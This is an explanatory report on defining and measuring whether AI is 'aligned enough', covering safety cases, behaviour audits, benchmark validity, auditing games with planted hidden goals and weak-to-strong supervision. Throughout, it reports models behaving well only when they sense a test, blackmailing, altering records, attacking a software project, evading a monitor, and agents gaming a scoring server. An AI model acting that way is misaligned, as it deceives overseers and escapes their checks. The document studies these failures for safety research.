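One definition of "aligned enough" starts from two goals. The first, safety, is avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second, benefits, is having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. People fail on alignment if they fail on safety. They solve it if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents and can safely use those agents' main useful abilities.

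Carlsmith separates this from two other ways of not failing:

| Outcome | Loss of control? | Superintelligent agents built? | Main abilities safely available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Avoided | No | No | Not applicable |
| Handled | No | Yes | No |
| Solved | No | Yes | Yes |

People who handle the problem might use a superintelligent agent only for mathematics, or only in a very restrictive environment. They could still get the main benefits in some other way, such as from AI with narrower abilities, and so could people who avoid the problem. Carlsmith writes that the world is avoiding the problem at present, though perhaps not for much longer.

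Carlsmith's definition is deliberately modest because his main concern is getting safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next, including the safety of later systems. It doesn't require AI systems with perfect motives, a method that would keep working for the most powerful systems anyone could ever build, or safety that lasts even for the next few decades. One developer could solve the problem in this sense even if another developer's AI had already escaped and it was too late to stop it. The definition also doesn't require people to use the benefits of AI well. A society that could cure cancer with its AI but chose not to would still count as having access to those benefits.

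This definition gives the field a goal, which it otherwise lacks, and the distinction between avoiding, handling and solving is useful in practice. A company that holds back its strongest model or confines it to a few tasks may be acting wisely, but it hasn't shown that the model is aligned. Like Soares's diamond-making machine, however, the definition provides no scale for measuring how far away success is. And no one can confirm the outcome in advance without giving a system a real chance to take control. Someone deciding whether to use a system today would still need a failure rate or a safety case to predict which row of the table would apply.

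### Fitness for alignment research

A developer could ask whether an AI system is aligned enough to be trusted with a particular job, without settling whether it is aligned in every respect. The job researchers discuss most is alignment research itself, because a system that people could trust with it might help solve the rest of the problem. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, among others, denies that current models are aligned well enough for people to hand this research over to them.

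*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. Its example is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. One copy advises the staff but can't run any code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question that would take a person a week or two to answer, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns a report resembling a research paper. The staff then reset the datacentre. The danger the paper addresses is sabotage, such as false results.

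To make the system honest, its developers train it through debates. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, so that honest answers win. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
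3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

The fourth claim sets this proposal apart from a bare failure rate because it requires the developer to base the threshold on the job, by showing that the company's other checks can handle the number of errors the threshold allows. Nuclear inspectors use the same approach, in which designers arrange the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability.

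Whether alignment research can absorb errors is less clear. Suppose a system writes 1,000 research reports with an error rate of 1 percent. Ten bad reports scattered at random would do limited harm, since other researchers would probably fail to reproduce them, but ten bad reports on whether the company's next model is safe could do a great deal of harm. The average error rate is the same in both cases, and a system that wanted to do harm would choose the second. Buhl and colleagues distinguish low-stakes alignment, where a few bad actions can't do serious damage, from high-stakes alignment, where a single one can. They think their research setting is plausibly low-stakes because its outputs are limited, the datacentre is reset regularly and the system isn't vastly superhuman.

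Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats AI research inside AI companies as a setting where sabotage could be serious. A system used there could influence the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. The two positions are compatible if the company isolates the system as thoroughly as Buhl and colleagues propose, but a system that does much of the company's research is hard to isolate.

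Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could have made a strong argument of this kind with the techniques available when they wrote. Developers would need evidence that a model had not deliberately avoided certain strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced, and nobody knew how to get that evidence. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument so tangled that neither side could find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues proposed a new form of debate to prevent this, but it relies on further assumptions.

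Fitness for a job is the proposal closest to the ordinary meaning of "enough". Developers can test a system on the job, and the people who run the job can say which errors they can tolerate. But a pass applies only to that job with the same safeguards, and a more capable system may find ways around safeguards that worked on its predecessor.

### A limit on the distance from an ideal system

Mathematicians often define "close enough" by bounding the difference between two things. For alignment, one could compare the actual system with an aligned system that made the same decisions, and require their results to roughly match. Buhl and colleagues cite a bound of this type, building on work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

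Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost compared with the best alternative. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining corrects a mistake, and let T be the total number of decisions. If the developers have a perfect training objective, they can keep the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, within

O(ρk√T)

The O means "up to a constant factor". Suppose that factor is 1, a decision can do at most one unit of harm, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the total shortfall is at most 100,000 units, an average of 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit on the average falls to 0.01, but the limit on the total rises to a million. The system's average behaviour approaches the ideal, but the accumulated harm may still grow.

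The bound is a guarantee, but it assumes, among other things, a perfect training objective, which is one that correctly rewards what people want. Finding such an objective is a large part of the alignment problem. Debate is meant to supply a good enough substitute. A theorem shows that if the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, a judge with limited time could reach the right answer to any question in a very large class, including many that the judge could never work through alone. It is unclear how far this holds for debaters with realistic computing power.

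The other crucial assumption is that ρ is small. People must be able to survive a mistake and then correct it by retraining. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be enormous and the bound would permit almost anything. Tests can't measure ρ directly because it depends on what the system could do in the world, and it tends to rise as systems become more capable and people give them more access. A formal definition makes the threshold exact, but someone still has to argue in a safety case that its conditions hold.

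### How developers decide now

In practice, the decision depends on an argument and on the people who judge it. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, lists levels of capability and what a developer should be able to show at each. Some of the levels are fairly precise. One applies when Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or when AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

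The safety requirements are much less precise. For AI systems with wide access and some capacity for deception, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the systems won't carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The policy sets no failure rate or probability for this. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge such arguments. It also presents these requirements as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow them alone.

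The company's chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If their case depends heavily on the claim that rival companies' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and a trust that oversees the company must also approve the decision.

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a fixed threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a cautious company paused alone, careless ones might set the pace. The capability levels had also become hard to apply. That same month, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling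 this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

Buhl and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had also promised safety cases for future models that cross its capability thresholds, and that OpenAI had promised something similar.

People who work with the models disagree about whether the models meet any such standard. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.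 Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Mills's sources are unnamed, and worried people may be more likely to speak to a reporter. Even so, the sources have unusually good access to the models, and they disagree about whether anyone should release them or train more. When the JET and TFTR teams calculated energy gain differently, other physicists could recalculate both results using the same rule, but no shared calculation could settle the dispute at Anthropic and OpenAI.

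Six days later, Anthropic delayed its newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company wanted time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," which makes the company's own satisfaction the condition for ending it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision more broadly as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

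### Whether "enough" can be a measurement

Some problems may never have a natural finishing point. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber said that public policy problems such as crime and poverty, unlike those of science, are "wicked" and have no stopping rule. A chemist working out the structure of an unknown compound knows what would count as an answer, but people working on poverty don't, because each way of describing the problem suggests a different solution, and more effort might always produce a better one. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and then declare the result good enough.

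On this view, protein-structure prediction had a measurable target because it resembles the chemist's problem. "Aligned enough" would be a decision about risk, and better tests could not turn it into a measurement.

Much of the evidence fits Rittel and Webber's view that people stop working on a problem like alignment for reasons outside the problem. For example, Anthropic's policy says that if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if the model were as dangerous as before.

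But less follows from this view than it seems, because every safety threshold is partly a decision. Legislators had to weigh health against cost to set the limit for lead in tap water before a laboratory could determine whether a town's water passed. It matters that they fixed the limit before the samples came in.

Developers could define "aligned enough" for a narrow failure by setting a maximum rate and testing against it. For example, a company might set a limit of one in 10,000 tasks for how often a coding assistant deletes a user's test files without permission. It would publish the limit, have outsiders draw 30,000 tasks from real work, and release the assistant only if it deleted no test files without permission in any of them. People could dispute the limit, and the company would have to repeat the test for each new model, but "aligned enough" would have a definite meaning for this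 failure and this use, and an assistant could fail the test.

People can set a limit on the risk of catastrophic failure, such as a 1 percent chance over a billion actions, but they can't run the 300 billion representative trials needed to find out whether a system meets it. They have to estimate the risk from an argument about the system's abilities, training and surroundings, and competent people can draw different conclusions from the same argument. They then have to decide how much risk to accept and whose estimate to believe. A developer that makes both choices about its own product, under pressure from rivals, can call almost any level of alignment enough.

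## Behaviour scores and safety benchmarks as partial measures

When a company argues that a model is safe enough to release, it relies partly on scores for how the model behaved in tests. Automated auditing, which Leike called the best alignment metric so far, produces such scores. Anthropic has used Petri, an auditing tool it released publicly in October 2025, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Developers usually report these results in a system card, the document that describes their tests of a new model.

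### From a scenario to a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an audit that starts from about 2,100 short scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. In some, a user asks for help with something harmful. Others give the model a chance to misbehave without being asked, and some involve routine work.

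A second AI model, the investigator, acts out each situation. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user, and either invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use or connects it to real tools on an isolated computer. If one approach doesn't work, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another, so a single session may contain dozens of conversations.

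A third model, the judge, reads the session and rates it on several dozen scales. Some cover a narrow behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and one is a catch-all called "misaligned behaviour". Ratings go up to 10, and lower is better on most scales. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model and averaged the ratings. The judge was Mythos 5, an earlier Claude model. Mythos 5 also served as an investigator, as did a version of it trained only to be helpful.

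Averages of this kind can hide rare, severe failures. Suppose one model gets a 10 in 41 of the 4,100 sessions and a 1, the best rating, in the rest. Another gets a 2 in 369 sessions and a 1 in the rest. Both average 1.09, although the first did something terrible in 1% of sessions and the second never did anything worse than a small lapse.

The averages also depend on which situations the audit includes. The judge rates nearly every session on nearly every scale, so a conversation about personal finances gets a rating for harmful sexual content. Adding more conversations about finance would improve the average on that scale even if the model didn't change. Anthropic therefore considers the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models."

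Scores are best compared within one version of the audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an earlier system card, reports a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour in Mythos Preview, but this can't be compared with a score from a later audit that uses different scenarios and a different judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to the public tool, added 70 scenarios.

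### Scores across model generations

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then described Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on the audit, with better scores than Mythos 5. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

The September card gives these audit results as charts, but it has exact figures for some related measures, including how often a model's report on its own work contradicted what it had done during training. An automatic classifier flagged only clear cases. On training tasks that all the models shared, it flagged 0.59 percent of Opus 4.6's attempts, 0.46 percent of Sonnet 4.6's, and between 0.16 and 0.30 percent for more recent models. Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.18 percent. This is an improvement on a fixed set of tasks, though most of it came early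 and the recent models differ little.

Another classifier flagged cases where models used or searched for passwords and other credentials they should not have had. On the older tasks, it never flagged Mythos 5.1, and every model's rate was below 0.01 percent. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43 percent. Anthropic could therefore have reported a rate of zero or 0.43 percent for the same model, depending on which tasks it counted.

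### Whether the score tracks alignment

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can check directly. An audit score has construct validity as a measure of alignment if models that score better more reliably pursue what people intend, including outside the audit.

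Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers establish that language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because people disagree about what terms such as "harmlessness" mean. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

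Benchmark results can also mislead when the test questions are chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers benchmarks published up to 2024, about 8 percent of which concerned alignment. It doesn't cover company audits, but its questions apply equally well to Anthropic's audit.

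The audit may not cover enough of what "alignment" means. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots, including very long tasks, teams of AI models working together, and languages other than English. It also accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to reveal. By the rule of three, even 4,100 sessions without a particular failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,400.

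Old test scenarios can also become less informative as developers fix the failures they expose. Anthropic found that leading models would blackmail people in certain fictional situations, and later models did much better on those tests. Anthropic reports that when researchers explored new simulated workplaces, they still found agents altering records and hiding code changes. The improvement on blackmail was probably real, but it did not extend to every kind of misconduct.

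A valid score should also predict what models do later, but the record on this is poor. Outside testers, rather than Anthropic's own evaluations, caught the most serious recent incidents, including Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during a British government test. Anthropic concedes that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging." Because of these incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though the model it was releasing at the time had a better audit score than Mythos 5.

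Different measures of the same property should also agree. Anthropic's audit rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 about equally. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, however, Mythos 5 attempted attacks far more often than Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory. NeuronFeed reports a milder disagreement from Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to fix prices, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The business result alone is therefore weak evidence against the audit, and the hacking result is stronger evidence.

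A score may also improve because models behave better only in tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by peralice, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on tasks that offer an easy way to cheat, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Peralice then added a line to the instructions for one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat, explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent with the same line. In other respects, such as misdescribing its own solutions, Fable 5.2 seemed about as dishonest as Opus 5.5. Peralice calls these results, which came from a few days' work, tentative, but they show how a threefold improvement in a score could overstate the improvement in conduct.

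Making a test more realistic does not always change its result. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing tool the instructions, tools and code that real coding assistants work with. A measure of how well the audit's transcripts passed for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. For that behaviour, the artificial setting does not seem to have distorted the score much. The distortion may be larger in newer models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5, but that the company published little about how much this changed the model's behaviour.

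Another weakness of the audit is that Claude models investigate and judge other Claude models, so they might miss the same problems or rate each other too favourably. For Mythos Preview, the results followed the same pattern with either of two investigators. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which no model since Opus 4.7 had done. This is a reason to have people or another company's model check a sample of the judge's ratings.

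### Safety scores that measured capability

Construct validity also requires that a score not measure something else under another name. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was.

They first built a capability score. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and similar skills, and rescaled each benchmark so that the models' average was 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results, its capability score is

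C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Principal component analysis sets the weights, w₁ to w₁₂, so that the models differ from each other as much as possible on C. C alone captured 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by C and by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

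| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to elicit harmful answers | −0.31 |
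| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

If C captures 71 percent of the variation across the twelve capability benchmarks, a typical one correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. At 0.8, TruthfulQA and ETHICS were therefore almost as closely tied to general capability as the benchmarks that defined it.

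Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, and recommended that researchers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and design benchmarks that lack this correlation.

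Suppose, for example, that scores on a truthfulness test have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and that a new model is one standard deviation more capable than the last, which scored about as expected for its capability. If the correlation between capability and test score is 0.81 and the relationship is roughly a straight line, we would expect the new model to score 8.1 points higher from its capability alone. If it scores 10 points higher, better safety training could explain only the remaining 1.9 points. Scores typically fall about 5.9 points above or below what capability predicts (10 × √(1 − 0.81²)), so the remaining 1.9 could easily be noise.

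The correlation for sycophancy is −0.67, so the same increase in capability would predict a fall of 6.7 points in the score. A developer whose new model matched the old score would have done something worthwhile, even though the score would not have improved.

The Brier score, which rates how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, is tied to accuracy by its mathematics alone. Lower scores are better. The score is the sum of a calibration error, which is zero if a model is right 60 percent of the time when it claims 60 percent confidence, and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. If a model is right with probability p and always states exactly that confidence, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.09 at 90 percent. The score improves by more than half, even though the model is perfectly calibrated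 in both cases. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 in language models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

### When alignment comes with capability

A benchmark can still measure the right thing when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model has to understand an instruction before it can follow it, and a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions. If greater capability makes models more truthful, their users benefit whether or not safety research contributed.

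Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They expect properties that correlate with capability to improve as models grow, and they advise safety researchers to work on other problems. They object mainly to who claims credit for the improvements. Credit matters a great deal when judging whether alignment research is working, but less when deciding whether to trust a particular model.

The benchmarks also suggest that some parts of alignment improve with capability more readily than others. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what is right, but worse on the sycophancy test, which measures how a model behaves when a user would prefer a particular answer. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that this distinction always holds. Mythos 5 is a later example of a gap between recognising what is right and doing it, though, since it could usually explain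 that its attack would harm a real person and still carried on.

Repeating the 2024 calculation on current models would test the reply directly. Anthropic's audits offer a rougher check. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 but got a similar audit score, and Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Opus 5 but got a slightly worse one. The audit score therefore doesn't simply follow capability, which supports its use as a measure and counts against the idea that alignment comes automatically with capability. But the comparison covers only a handful of models from one company, which changed its training between releases, so it cannot separate the effects of capability and training.

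Anthropic's more capable model, Mythos 5.1, did worse on some measures. It was less honest than recent Claude models when instructed to state a falsehood it judged fairly harmless. It was also among the best models the company had tested at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. A single audit average would combine these results with the model's improvements.

### One index from many scores

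If no single score is enough, perhaps researchers could combine many into one index and use that as the target. An index needs weights, and the weights can decide which model wins. Take two invented models with scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 90 | 75 |
| Refusing misuse | 60 | 85 |
| Staying within set limits | 80 | 70 |
| **Index with equal weights** | 76.7 | 76.7 |
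| **Index with honesty counted twice** | 80.0 | 76.3 |
| **Index with misuse counted twice** | 72.5 | 78.8 |

Models A and B tie with equal weights, but A scores higher if honesty counts most, and B scores higher if misuse does. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records might reasonably give honesty the most weight, while a company offering a chatbot to the public might give misuse the most. More testing would not settle which weighting is right.

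Equal weights are also a choice, and so is the scale. If every model scores between 85 and 95 for honesty but anywhere from 20 to 90 for refusing misuse, a plain average ranks them mostly by their refusal scores.

Researchers could let the data choose the weights, as Ren and colleagues did for capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest model behind this approach, in which several tests all reflect one hidden trait. In a common form of it, the score of model i on test j is

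xᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the trait, λⱼ is how strongly the test reflects it and eᵢⱼ is error. If this is a good description and the errors are small, almost any positive weights produce the same ranking, because every test is measuring f. Tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should broadly agree about which models reason well.

Among the safety benchmarks of 2024, scores on ETHICS rose with model capability, while scores for resistance to sycophancy fell. If principal component analysis were used to combine such scores into a single index, it would probably give these two opposite signs, so a model could raise its index score by flattering its users.

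Protein-structure researchers also used an index, GDT_TS, which gives equal weight to four percentages that overlap and so usually rise together. The economic gain measure proposed for fusion combines ten quantities that have little in common, but each affects a plant's income or costs, so their effects can all be expressed in money. Alignment researchers have not agreed on how much a lie should count relative to a broken rule.

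If one model beats another on every score, the weights don't matter, and researchers could report that progress without an index. This may not happen often. For example, Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Opus 5, but was less prone to ignoring explicit limits. The audit's catch-all scale still ranks Opus 5 slightly ahead, based on the weights implicit in the judge model's ratings. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of a composite property separately, but say a combined score can help where no single measure is adequate. Publishing an index with its parts and weights would let readers apply their own weights.

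Even if the weights of an index were agreed, somebody would still have to choose the score that counts as finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons. The results went up again and the company judged that they had not crossed its threshold, but readers could not tell what result would have crossed it. With a behaviour score, a developer could at least set the failing mark before running the audit. It would still need to know which failures the audit can detect, which it can find out by planting some in a model beforehand.

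## Known-answer tests and the dispute over scoring alignment research

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model on purpose, which gives them an answer key, and count how often investigators who don't know what the flaw is find it. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, is also a blind test, but its hidden answers came from nature, while the researchers who run an auditing game have to invent theirs.

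### Finding a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that stand in for human judges during training. They then trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators found the goal.

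Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody who has learned the answer can play again. Building the model for the game also took a lot of work, which Marks estimated, in a comment under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, at 8 to 12 months for one person working full-time. He thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

AI agents can play the same game any number of times because each copy starts without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, introduced three such agents. One, an investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal computations. It found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs, and often failed because it stuck with an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and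 pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Much of that gain may have come from repetition, since four independent attempts at 13 percent would include at least one success 43 percent of the time.

Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher named. In 88 percent of runs, its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The last agent searched for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones, although a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged. Anthropic had only one model with a hidden goal, so it used the same game to improve the investigator and to grade it, which may have inflated the result.

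Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each one to an open model in two ways, either through example conversations that displayed the behaviour or through documents that described it. Then they trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave 56 models.

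Their investigator, a small Claude model, questions a test model at length and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. This is generous, because nine false accusations cost the investigator nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
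|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Has the model continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Forces the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies the results of an automated behaviour audit | 30.9% |
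| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Without the helper, another model that writes a wide range of prompts, the three best tools did no better than plain chat. Petri, the tool behind Anthropic's behaviour scores, was at a disadvantage here because most of its standard scenarios concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

The averages depend heavily on how the researchers made the test models, so a different mix of models would have given different averages. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups trained on documents, which implies only about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve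 did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles a future misaligned model.

Treutlein, who had worked on the 2025 game, ran a test with Bowman and colleagues that was closer to a real decision about whether to release a model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), they trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs with the help of Anthropic's usual automated audit. He got all five right. The chance of doing that by tossing a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

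On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they meant to do harm, but that evidence was lost in averages over about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The game shows that this kind of audit can catch a careless saboteur, but because none of the three had learned to hide, it doesn't show whether the audit would catch one that had.

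### Performance gap recovered

Another kind of known-answer test concerns supervision. If AI systems become much cleverer than people, their trainers will sometimes reward wrong answers because they can't recognise the right ones. Nobody can score this problem directly, since nobody would have the correct answers. Researchers instead let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor and train a stronger model on the weak model's judgements. They hold back the correct answers and use them only to mark the result. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

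PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The weak supervisor's score is how well the weak model does on the task. The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor gets 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the strong model reaches 75 percent under weak supervision, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

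PGR is unstable when the two models' scores are close. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, one percentage point gained by chance adds 0.5 to PGR. Calculating PGR also requires a measurable ceiling, which would be missing in the situation the test is meant to represent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise this number. The models being trained had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.97 would mean a result of 89.1 percent.

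The gains partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved results by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They tested only that idea, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail on larger models, though nobody had shown that they work on those models either.

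The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. On code, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so some worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks and disqualified the entries, but they had predicted none of them, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

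In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a similar score for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each benchmark, they measured how much a method closed the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 percent.

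These gains generalized better. The agents closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking. On all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Scoring each method on several benchmarks at once may have helped, because a trick that works on one dataset is less likely to work on all of them. Cheating was also rarer, with a monitor finding attempts in 39 of about 1,600 runs.

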